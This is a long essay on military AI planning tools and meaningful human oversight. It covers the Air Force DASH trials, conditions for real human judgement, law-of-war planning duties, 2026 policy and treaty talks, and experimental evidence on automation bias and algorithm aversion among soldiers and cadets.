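The Air Force has published more figures than anyone else on people and planning software working together. In its DASH trials, teams of programmers from companies and the military build tools within about two weeks, and operators try them in simulated battles. According to Air Force figures in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, software in the first trial, in April 2025, made a command staff's decisions seven times faster, but that figure measures only speed.

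The Air Force's DASH-2 wargame in July 2025 compared crews working alone with crews using software that matched weapons to targets. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that when a task arrived, the software produced a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons. Ohlund reported that recommendations came 16 times faster with the software. The best-known comparison from the same trial, eight seconds versus 16 minutes, implies a 120-fold difference, so the two figures probably measure different things.

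For a supervisor, the number of options matters more than the exact speed. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions, or roughly 300 per problem. The software ranked them by the commander's intent and the evolving situation, which leaves an officer to look at the top of the list after the software has done most of the selecting.

One company's recommendations were valid only about 70 per cent of the time, although a single correction to the algorithm would have raised that above 90. At 70 per cent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, a Space Force general gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor being proposed without regard to cloud. An experienced operator who knows the weather can catch that quickly. Other mistakes are harder to see. A staff sergeant told DefenseScoop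 that he would automatically have thought of a reconnaissance aircraft where a satellite might do better, and that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The tools can therefore give an officer more options, including some that the officer cannot properly check.

In DASH-3, later that year, 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those people produced. Ohlund listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship, and put the crews under time pressure. Most participants had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also worked with unclassified substitutes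 for their usual networks and data.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages. Under pressure, the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it, while the best software did not. But the company behind the winning tool had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97 per cent result therefore depended on the people who prepared the data as well as on the tool. The U.S. Air Force says operators also had to enter the weather by hand, as closed airfields or delays. This made the trial a weak test of the problem that tools had handled badly in DASH-2.

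The result is still informative despite these conditions, because war also brings stress, unfamiliar problems and junior staff, and software that retains the whole briefing has an advantage there. The scope of the test is a bigger limitation. Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model, and Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use. A lieutenant who took part described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, but she still had to find and fix what was missing.

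Those tools date from 2025, and two later rounds went further. In May 2026, a trial called MASH linked three functions: identifying possible actions against a target, matching weapons or other means to it, and building the full course of action. An orchestrator from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between different companies' tools. One captain said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single task, and that it could now finish five or six in that time. The team had also had a week's practice, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that the data were still being analyzed.

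The July 2026 round added changes to the rules of engagement during play. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no accuracy figures for that round. Ohlund said the trials are moving towards ambiguous problems in which operators weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer". These problems are closer to a commander's work but much harder to score.

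### Would human review make a better plan worse?

The DASH-3 result could be used to argue that if machines write better plans than people do, human review will mostly make those plans worse, and armed forces should stop asking for it. Liikola and Blomvall come close to this argument when they warn that human-centred decision making may become a limiting factor if planning methods do not change. Wilcox and Metcalf note speculation that commanders will one day carry out machine strategies that are valid but incomprehensible, but they reject that prospect.

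The evidence that machines write better plans is limited. DASH-3 showed it for one step, one tool and one set of conditions, and in DASH-2 the software made errors about as often as people did. But the tools are improving quickly, and oversight that depends on their performing poorly would not last. This section therefore assumes that machines do write better plans and examines what that means for oversight.

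The argument also assumes that someone who writes worse plans must be a harmful reviewer. That depends on how well the person tells good plans from bad ones and on what replaces a rejected plan. Let p be the share of machine plans that are viable and q the share of replacements that are viable. The reviewer correctly rejects a share d of the bad plans and mistakenly rejects a share f of the good ones. Review then raises the overall share of viable plans if

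d / f > [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [q / (1 − q)]

If people write the replacements, the figures from DASH-3 give p = 0.97 and q = 0.48, so the right-hand side is about 35. A reviewer who caught 70 per cent of the bad plans would have to reject fewer than 2 per cent of the good ones. Few people could manage that, so the argument is largely correct in this case.

Suppose the officer sends the plan back and the system supplies another of the same average quality. Then q is also 0.97 and the right-hand side falls to 1. Review now helps as long as the officer rejects bad plans more often than good ones, which is a much easier condition to meet. The calculation assumes that the second plan does not share the first one's flaw. If all ten options use infrared weapons under cloud, rejecting one achieves nothing, and the officer has to tell the system about the cloud. The calculation also treats all failures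 as equal, although a commander would accept many small delays to avoid one disaster.

Reviewers may also have information that the software lacks. DASH-3 could not measure the value of this, because both sides worked from the same briefing. In the river example, the engineer who has just measured the southern bridge may be in the headquarters. A planner who would have written a worse plan than the agents can still improve the agents' plan by passing on the engineer's measurements.

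The most serious problem is that a viable plan may not be acceptable. The Air Force assessed whether options were viable and tactically valid. Of the Marine Corps' five tests for a course of action, such a score mostly measures feasibility and, to a lesser degree, suitability. It gives little indication of whether what the plan would sacrifice is acceptable. The faster plan for the port would mean more deaths at the bridge, and the safer one would be two days late. They could both work, so a score of 97 per cent gives the commander no reason to prefer either.

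Commanders can write down their preferences, such as how much delay they would accept to save a given number of lives, and let the agents apply them. This would settle many cases, and it is a good reason to state the intent in detail. But commanders may not know these preferences until they see the options, and even when they do, writing them down is part of supervising the agents.

An officer who recalculates fuel loads by hand and overrules better software will do harm, possibly to soldiers and civilians. The case for leaving the arithmetic to software will grow stronger as the tools improve, but it is not a reason for officers to stop asking where the fuel figures came from or deciding whether the lives saved would justify a two-day delay.

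## What makes a human decision meaningful

Armed forces usually answer worries about AI planning with one short argument. The Department of War's promise that commanders remain in charge of every decision is a version of it. Written out, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person gives the final approval to every plan.
2. Whoever gives the final approval decides.
3. Therefore human judgement is preserved.

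In most planning systems, a human does give final approval. A commander decides in a formal sense if the order has no force without their signature. But deciding can also mean weighing a case and reaching a view on it. Final approval alone doesn't show that the commander decided in this second sense, which is the one that involves judgement.

### Does the approver decide?

Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that with agents built on language models, the person who approves an action often does not determine the outcome. By the time an officer sees a recommended course of action, the agent's choices of what to look for and how to interpret it have settled most of the outcome. Davidovic compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but leaves out the alibi and the video that supports it. Because of that selection,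 the prosecutor charges an innocent person in good faith.

Defenders of the premise point to the commander's authority. Global Security Review argues that humans remain in the loop because targeting is still a command process, in which AI organises the data and commanders decide which risks are acceptable. A commander who will not accept the deaths at the northern bridge does have the authority to refuse the fast plan, however the agents arrived at it. But the commander can only weigh the risks described in the plan.

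A better defence is that Davidovic's argument would rule out too many human decisions. Prosecutors have always relied on the police to select evidence, and generals have relied on their staffs. If choosing on the basis of evidence that someone else selected did not count as deciding, hardly any commander in history would have decided anything.

Prosecutors and generals both have more than one source of information. A defence lawyer looks for omitted evidence, such as a video, and police in England must follow lines of inquiry that point away from a suspect as well as towards one. A general can put the same question separately to the intelligence officer, the lawyer and the brigade commander. Someone making a decision can rely on what other people select and still exercise judgement, as long as they have some way of discovering what those people left out.

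Davidovic doubts that officers can have this with language-model agents. Nobody can follow an agent through thousands of data streams in real time, and if another AI system monitors the agent, the same doubt applies to that system. This argument is convincing for software that fuses sensor data during a battle, but less so for a campaign plan, which a staff may have days to examine, because a planner can telephone the engineers about one bridge without following everything the agents did.

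Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security, but disagrees that humans should therefore have more direct control. Pilots of the U.S. Navy's F/A-18 keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot is still responsible, which shows that responsibility can be safely separated from hands-on control. But a catapult launch has one agreed aim, to get the aircraft safely off the deck, while the commander at the river still has to decide how many lives or days the cranes are worth.

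### Five conditions

One way to tell whether an officer has judged a plan or merely approved it is to ask whether they would have decided differently if the plan had been bad. An officer who signs good and bad plans alike adds nothing to them. To exercise judgement, the officer must be able to tell good plans from bad ones and act on the difference.

The officer has to understand the plan's purpose and the assumptions it depends on, such as the missing load limit, well enough to know what would make the plan bad. The officer doesn't need to know how a language model works inside.

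To make a meaningful decision about a plan, an officer needs at least one source of information independent of the AI agents that wrote it, such as an engineer who measured the bridge or an analyst who has looked at the original drone footage. If everything the officer knows about the plan comes from those agents, the officer will also miss whatever the agents missed.

**Time.** The officer needs enough time to compare the plan with the evidence and follow up on any doubts. How much is enough depends on the stakes and on what the officer already knows, so no fixed number of minutes suits every decision.

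A meaningful decision requires real freedom to refuse. A legal right to say no is of little use if refusal leaves the corps without a plan on the morning of the attack, or if superiors treat every refusal as obstruction. The officer needs a workable alternative, such as a later start or a staff that can finish the plan by hand.

**Answerability.** An officer can have understanding, evidence, time and freedom and still not use them. Officers are more likely to have reasons for a decision if they expect to explain it to someone who knows the subject. The threat of punishment if things go wrong is not enough, because officers can be punished for decisions they never understood.

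Annett and Giordano (2026) offer a similar standard in *Losing the Loop*, an essay for the US National Defense University. They define meaningful involvement as a sustained ability to "understand, allow, challenge, and/or override" a system's outputs. The "and/or" makes this too broad, since someone who could only allow an output would qualify, although the essay also requires involvement to be active and informed. Annett and Giordano also accept that people can exercise judgement earlier, through the design of a system. This is useful for planning, because a commander who has explained what a "usable" port includes has already judged part of any plan that follows, though only for the circumstances they foresaw.

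One person need not meet all five conditions. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* describes agency as distributed between people and machines in many places and across networked systems. In a headquarters, the engineer may have the evidence, the lawyer the understanding and the commander the freedom to refuse. Together they can judge the plan well, provided the commander hears any doubts the engineer has before signing it.

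### Three officers

Consider three officers who each receive the agents' options for taking the port.

Anyone reviewing an approval should ask what the officer knew beforehand as well as how long the file was open. Suppose a colonel opens a file, looks at the option ranked first and signs after 30 seconds. If the colonel has not seen the operation before, this is approval without judgement. There was no time to identify the plan's assumptions, let alone check them, and the colonel would have signed a bad plan just as quickly. But if the colonel spent the previous day working on the plan and was waiting only for the rain forecast, 30 seconds is long enough to read the forecast and finish the decision.

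A brigadier who rejects all the agents' options and asks for others may be exercising independent judgment. If the brigadier has noticed that every option uses the northern bridge, and asks for one that treats the southern bridge's load limit as unknown, the rejection is based on a real weakness in the plans. A brigadier who simply distrusts software would have rejected even a perfect plan. One way to tell the difference is to ask the brigadier what an acceptable option would look like. Even a well-founded request goes back to the same agents, so the brigadier should also send someone to check the load limit with the engineers.

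Suppose a general has a full day, a good staff, a direct line to the engineers and the authority to postpone the attack, but approves the plan without thinking about it. The plan is sound, and the corps takes the port with its cranes intact. The only thing missing was the general's judgement. A headquarters that counts only outcomes would record a success, and would discover the problem only when the general approved a bad plan in the same way. Asking the general beforehand why the corps should cross in the north would have revealed the problem immediately.

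### What the main formulas demand

Governments and philosophers have proposed terms for the same idea, mostly when discussing weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised "meaningful human control" in 2013 as a standard for autonomous weapons. The term gained wide support partly because it did not specify what "meaningful" meant.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), using two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. Under the tracing condition, its outcomes must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for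 its effects.

In the river example, the agents satisfy tracking if they change the plan when the commander says that the cranes must survive, and change it again when the engineer reports that the southern bridge will carry tanks. They fail tracking if they keep rejecting the bridge because their memory contains only the word "unsuitable". On this account, final approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for tracking, because a system could respond to all the right reasons without being approved and could be approved while responding to none of them.

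The tracing condition is harder to satisfy in a multi-agent system. It requires at least one person who understands enough of the whole. However, one company may supply the language model, another the orchestrator and a third the data, while the commander knows the operation but none of the software. A headquarters may not have such a person unless it trains and appoints one. Tracing is also a weak guarantee on its own, because that person could be a designer who has never heard of the port.

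The United States uses different wording. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, reissued in 2023, requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Kahn explains that American policy deliberately refers to judgement because the wording covers the whole range of military AI and makes clear that people remain responsible when a system is autonomous. It also allows for cases like the catapult launch, where direct control does harm. But the wording is vague, since the directive does not define "appropriate". The design requirement also concerns what a system allows, so a colonel who signs in 30 seconds may have a system that meets it by allowing a great deal of judgement. The directive does separately tell the people who use such weapons to do so with appropriate care.

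Negotiators in the UN talks on autonomous weapons combined the terms "judgment" and "control". Their draft, as Davidovic quotes it, calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to comply with the law of war. This is more demanding than the American phrase because it keeps "control", but "context-appropriate" leaves each government almost as much discretion.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of states have joined it. The declaration calls for training personnel to understand a system's limits and make informed judgements about its use. It also calls for states to reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice.

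| Formula | Does it cover planning software? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, as tracking and tracing | Yes, in principle, since the conditions can apply to any autonomous system | None |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment (Directive 3000.09) | No, unless the software is part of a weapon system, for example by suggesting targets to its operator | Binding inside the US military |
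| Context-appropriate human judgement and control (UN draft) | No, only weapons that select and engage targets | None |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | Yes, including software that only makes recommendations | None, a political commitment |

The gap for planning software matters because such software influences more of an operation than a weapon does. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that autonomous weapons operate only while a mission is under way, whereas decision-support systems can also influence the objectives, the target lists and the choice of means. A weapon that misidentifies a target may strike it at once, but a decision-support system's mistake causes harm only if a person acts on it, which gives that person a chance to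 prevent the harm. This safeguard is lost if the person becomes a "passive approver", which Blanchard and Bruun warn can result from over-reliance on the system.

### Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack

The law of war applies to the planning of attacks. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians, and must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Britain and most other NATO members have ratified the protocol. The United States has not, though it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

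The words "plan or decide" cover both the targeting officers who prepare a strike and the commander who approves it, so both must verify the target. If the officers miss a school next to a fuel depot, the commander may still discover it by asking questions. AI agents that do the planning cannot take over the officers' legal duty, because software has no legal duties. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, holds that the people who plan, decide on and carry out operations must fulfil these obligations themselves.

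The people who set up the agents, delegate work to them and prepare their output for the commander may count as planners, even if none of them wrote any of the plan, so a headquarters should record who they are. If nobody has really examined the targets before the commander does, the commander has to do the verification that two groups used to share, so agents that save staff time can increase the work that the law requires of the commander.

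Article 57 also requires that, when several military objectives would bring a similar advantage, the attacker choose the one expected to cause the least danger to civilians. Suppose the strike subagent finds that hitting the rail junction or the fuel depot would delay the enemy by a similar time, but families live beside the depot. If the subagent drops the junction because the depot scores slightly higher, the commander sees only the depot and may approve the strike without anyone having made the comparison the law requires.

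How much people have to check depends on what is feasible, which governments generally understand as what is practicable in the circumstances. Agents could raise that standard, because when software can compare every proposed target with the no-strike list in seconds, it is hard to excuse a staff that did not do so. But a commander might argue that 50 targets an hour left no time for a closer look. That excuse is weak in deliberate planning, because the headquarters chose the pace, but stronger in dynamic targeting, when a missile launcher may move within minutes.

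*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) examines reported Israeli practice since October 2023 and argues that these systems, though commonly described as mere aids, increasingly take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. Used this way, they can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. This concern fits the rail junction example, where the legally important choice occurs before any officer looks at the screen.

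But the treaty does not mention machines, and lawyers still disagree about how far a commander may rely on them, which Blanchard and Bruun treat as an open question. A commander may surely rely on software to calculate a blast radius, just as they may rely on a printed table. Judging whether the expected deaths are excessive is different, because it depends on what the attack is worth. An officer who accepts an agent's answer to that question without forming a view has arguably not made the assessment. The general who approves a sound plan without thinking is in a similar position. Article 57 requires people to take precautions, and a lucky outcome does not show that they did.

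These detailed rules apply to attacks, so they do not cover most of a campaign plan, such as the choice of a bridge or a supply route. Article 57 does require constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, which would cover sending tanks down a road full of refugees, but it does not specify what a planner has to do to show such care.

### The rules in December 2026

American policy in 2026 did more to encourage the use of agents than to define how people should supervise them. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Davidovic quotes, calls for "agentic networks for warfighting" and for agents in work from campaign planning onwards. It also instructs officials to add a clause to AI service contracts permitting "any lawful use".

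That demand was central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. The August ruling for the company covered only one of two supply-chain risk designations, which rested on different laws. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the President and the Secretary of War must balance the competing risks (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling concerns who may limit the use of a model and does not settle what an officer must do before approving its output.

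The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 was still the reference point in the summer of 2026. In July, Tan argued for updating its definitions (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026). In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise such judgement, which is a stronger requirement than designing systems that allow it. The colonel who signs in 30 seconds could fail to meet it.

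The draft would also require that operators be able to supervise the systems, intervene and take manual control. Controllers would have to receive adequate monitoring data, and the systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. A repository would collect failures and near misses. These provisions would help with freedom to refuse and with answerability. They would do less for evidence, because the monitoring data would come from the system under supervision. The Arms Control Association's account mentions no requirement about time. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

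The draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, but its requirements focus on the use of force, so they would fit a tool that nominates targets better than one that plans supply. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill, which Congress had not passed by early December.

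The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), applies to AI throughout the department, whether or not a weapon is involved, so it clearly covers planning software. It implements the ministry's ethical principles, which require the relevant people to understand a system's outputs appropriately and someone to be clearly responsible for them. Senior officers in each part of the department oversee compliance. These principles closely match the conditions of understanding and answerability. But JSP 936 is internal policy that the ministry can change without Parliament, and a general duty to understand outputs does not guarantee planners an independent source or extra time.

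States that wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons suffered a setback in November at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons. A clear majority initially backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, but the conference works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened during the last night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both expressions. By half past three, the states had agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold favours a treaty, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on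 autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

Even a strong protocol might not have covered the planning agents in this example, because the talks concern weapons that select and engage targets. Decision-support systems remain largely unregulated by comparison, according to the Asser Institute's *Experts urge immediate safeguards on military use of AI Decision-Support systems*. Blanchard and Bruun say governments could add these systems to the weapons talks, start a separate process, or take no specific approach. The November result makes adding them to the talks less attractive, since Russia and the United States could then veto rules for planning software too. A separate process could avoid the veto by working without consensus, but the states that build the most capable systems might then stay away.

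## Automation bias and its opposite

The Political Declaration and the UN draft on autonomous weapons both ask states to reduce automation bias. The usual worry is that people trust military AI too much. Recent experiments with soldiers and cadets found less overtrust than many lawyers and ethicists expected, and in some cases found too little trust. The difference matters for oversight because a warning that makes officers doubt bad advice may also make them doubt good advice.

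### What counts as automation bias

*Not by widgets alone*, an Armed Forces Journal article about the U.S. Army's Patriot missile crews, defines automation bias as "unwarranted over-reliance on automation". This bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice even though better evidence is available. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

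If an agent reports that the southern bridge cannot carry tanks, and a major drops the bridge from the plan despite having the engineer's measurement showing that it can, the major has made an error of commission. If the agents' list of risks on the northern route leaves out a stretch of road that floods, and the major doesn't make the usual check of the road because the list looks complete, that is an error of omission. The second error is harder to notice because nothing on the screen is false.

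Complacency means checking a system too little because it is usually right. It can last for months without doing any harm, as long as the system makes no mistakes. Complacency is one cause of automation bias, which appears in the decisions people make.

Anchoring is the tendency to favor the first figure or option a person sees, whether it comes from a machine or another person. If a colleague had suggested the northern bridge first, the major might have stuck to it just as firmly. Anchoring and automation bias are hard to separate in practice. Fingerprint examiners, for example, work from a list of possible matches that software has ranked by similarity. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which researchers shuffled this list before giving it to examiners, who spent more time on whichever print was ranked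 highest. They may have trusted the software or simply started at the top. An officer who reads the first few of 300 ranked options could be doing either.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is right. The same officer can show both automation bias and algorithm aversion, for instance by trusting the software too much on fuel and too little on bridges.

Finally, an officer may follow the machine's advice because a procedure requires it, perhaps while suspecting that the advice is wrong. Making officers more sceptical would not solve that problem, because the procedure causes it. The player who deferred to Donovan in the Army War College wargame is a better example of automation bias, since the team already knew the plan was flawed and no rule required them to keep it.

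### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The members of the public were 25 or younger and had attended university, so they were similar to the cadets in age and education.

Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, judging by the taper of its wings, its wing tips and its tail. They practised on five aircraft, learning after each one whether they had been right. They then judged ten more, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features hidden. After most of their answers they received advice and could change their mind. The advice supposedly came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the instructions described as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing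 testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

The main results cover AI advice on the five easier aircraft, where participants could see enough to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice, right or wrong | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
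| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. About half the advice was wrong. If exactly half of the cadets' 516 trials included wrong advice, their 20 errors were 7.8 per cent of those 258 trials. The same calculation gives 18 per cent for the public. Both results are close to the adjusted estimates, which come from 870 trials with wrong advice and account for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

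The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues write that they considered only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but their totals match all the AI advice on the easier aircraft. The totals therefore seem to include people who already had the right answer and had no reason to switch. If half the advice was correct, 229 refusals would mean that cadets rejected 89 per cent of the correct advice, which is implausible for people who identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. Most of the counted refusals were probably cases where the cadet already agreed with the advice.

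If the cadets' first answers were as accurate as their practice answers, correct advice contradicted them about 59 times, and they switched in about 29 of those cases. By this rough correction, they rejected about half of the advice that could have helped them, but the true share could be well above or below that, depending on how accurate their first answers were. The study therefore doesn't establish that aversion was far more common than bias, or that cadets and the public were equally averse.

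The difference in automation bias is better supported, though trust in machines may not explain all of it. The public averaged 52 per cent on the practice aircraft, about what guessing would achieve, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, but a score based on five aircraft is a crude measure of skill.

The cadets switched their answers about as often when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI (6.5 per cent of trials) as when it was labelled as coming from a human analyst (6.1 per cent). This suggests that some of the errors come from a readiness to take advice from any source. A summary table in the paper gives an overall rate of about 14 per cent, so the comparison between the two rates is more reliable than the rates themselves.

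The description of the adviser's testing mattered more. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But in this experiment the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing. Relying on such a claim is more sensible when it comes from an independent tester than when it comes from a company's marketing material.

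Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more careful, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the explanation based on AI exposure, because knowledge of AI and experience with it did not predict who followed wrong advice. Timing could also explain the difference, since the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after chatbots had become common. They reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true, but people's reactions to advice labelled as AI may have changed in those three years.

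The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It took a median of 12 minutes, so it did not test how people perform at the end of a long shift. It involved no agents or plans. The cadets had the evidence and the advice in front of them, whereas an officer reviewing a ten-day plan has to find the evidence.

### A little knowledge of AI

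The 702 members of the public came from a survey of 9,000 adults described in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to be more discerning. To test this, they combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of it into a single score. People with the lowest scores had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent for people with the highest scores.

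The curve fits the theory, but it measures how often people switched regardless of whether the advice was right, so someone who switches less may be rejecting good advice as well as bad. More usefully, the study also found that among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background made better use of the advice, and their accuracy rose from around 50 to nearly 70 per cent.

The results for the top of the scale also come from few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The survey compared different people at one time and didn't train anyone. Its results are still a reason to test officers after a short introductory course on AI, since such a course might take them only to the peak of the curve.

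### Studies of soldiers and senior officers

The largest recent military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Its researchers built a replica of a real decision-support system for targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel (abstract reproduced in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, describes the results in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

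The comparison shows which source soldiers preferred, but it doesn't show how well they would catch a bad recommendation. A soldier who approved all of the human recommendations and nine in ten of the machine's without reading any of them would count as averse to algorithms. Removing the difference is an improvement only if the machine's recommendations deserve the extra trust.

Australian researchers tested whether correct and incorrect AI labels change what people do (Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Eighty-one trainee officers played gunners protecting a patrol. Each watched 12 short clips and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the wrong labels made a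 statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. In one set of clips, the trainees made more mistakes when the person held a camera than when they held a rifle, so correct labels could have helped.

This could mean that people rely on their own eyes when they can see the target. But Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. A study of 81 people can also miss a moderate effect. Planners cannot rely on sight in the same way, because quantities such as a corps's fuel consumption are not visible.

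Senior officers are the most likely to approve a campaign plan. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed such officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They trusted a fictional AI system more if it was highly precise, left people some control and was subject to international regulation. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.70 for the most precise system and 0.59 for the least precise. The survey measured attitudes, though, and an officer who values human control in a survey may still accept a bad recommendation at work.

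Participants in these experiments answered individually, but planning staffs work in groups. The Modern War Institute's *When AI is wrong will our leaders know* describes a study of flight crews who received wrong cues from an automated system. They followed the cues more often than crews who had only a paper checklist, and they talked less with one another before deciding. If the same happens in a headquarters, the engineer who knows about the bridge may not mention it.

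### Patriot and the Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The system had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. People could have stopped the system from firing. Patriot's manufacturer describes its operations as automated with a human override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

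These shootdowns are a standard example of automation bias, but the crews had other reasons to fire. U.S. Central Command blamed a fault in the transponder that should have identified the Tornado as friendly. It found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and had followed its procedures and rules of engagement, Aerospace Daily & Defense Report wrote. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, found that the operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had been trained to trust the system, MIT Technology Review reported. The Army's own assessment traced the crews' apparent failings to decisions that software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier, according to Armed Forces Journal.

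The crews may also have trusted the machine too much, but the shootdowns cannot prove it, because a sceptical crew that followed the same procedures might have fired too. An armed force should train crews differently if they were biased, but change the procedure if they were obeying a bad one. Kahn and colleagues attribute such errors to senior decisions rather than to an operator's bias.

Rejecting an automated system's correct output can be just as deadly as trusting a wrong one. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output.

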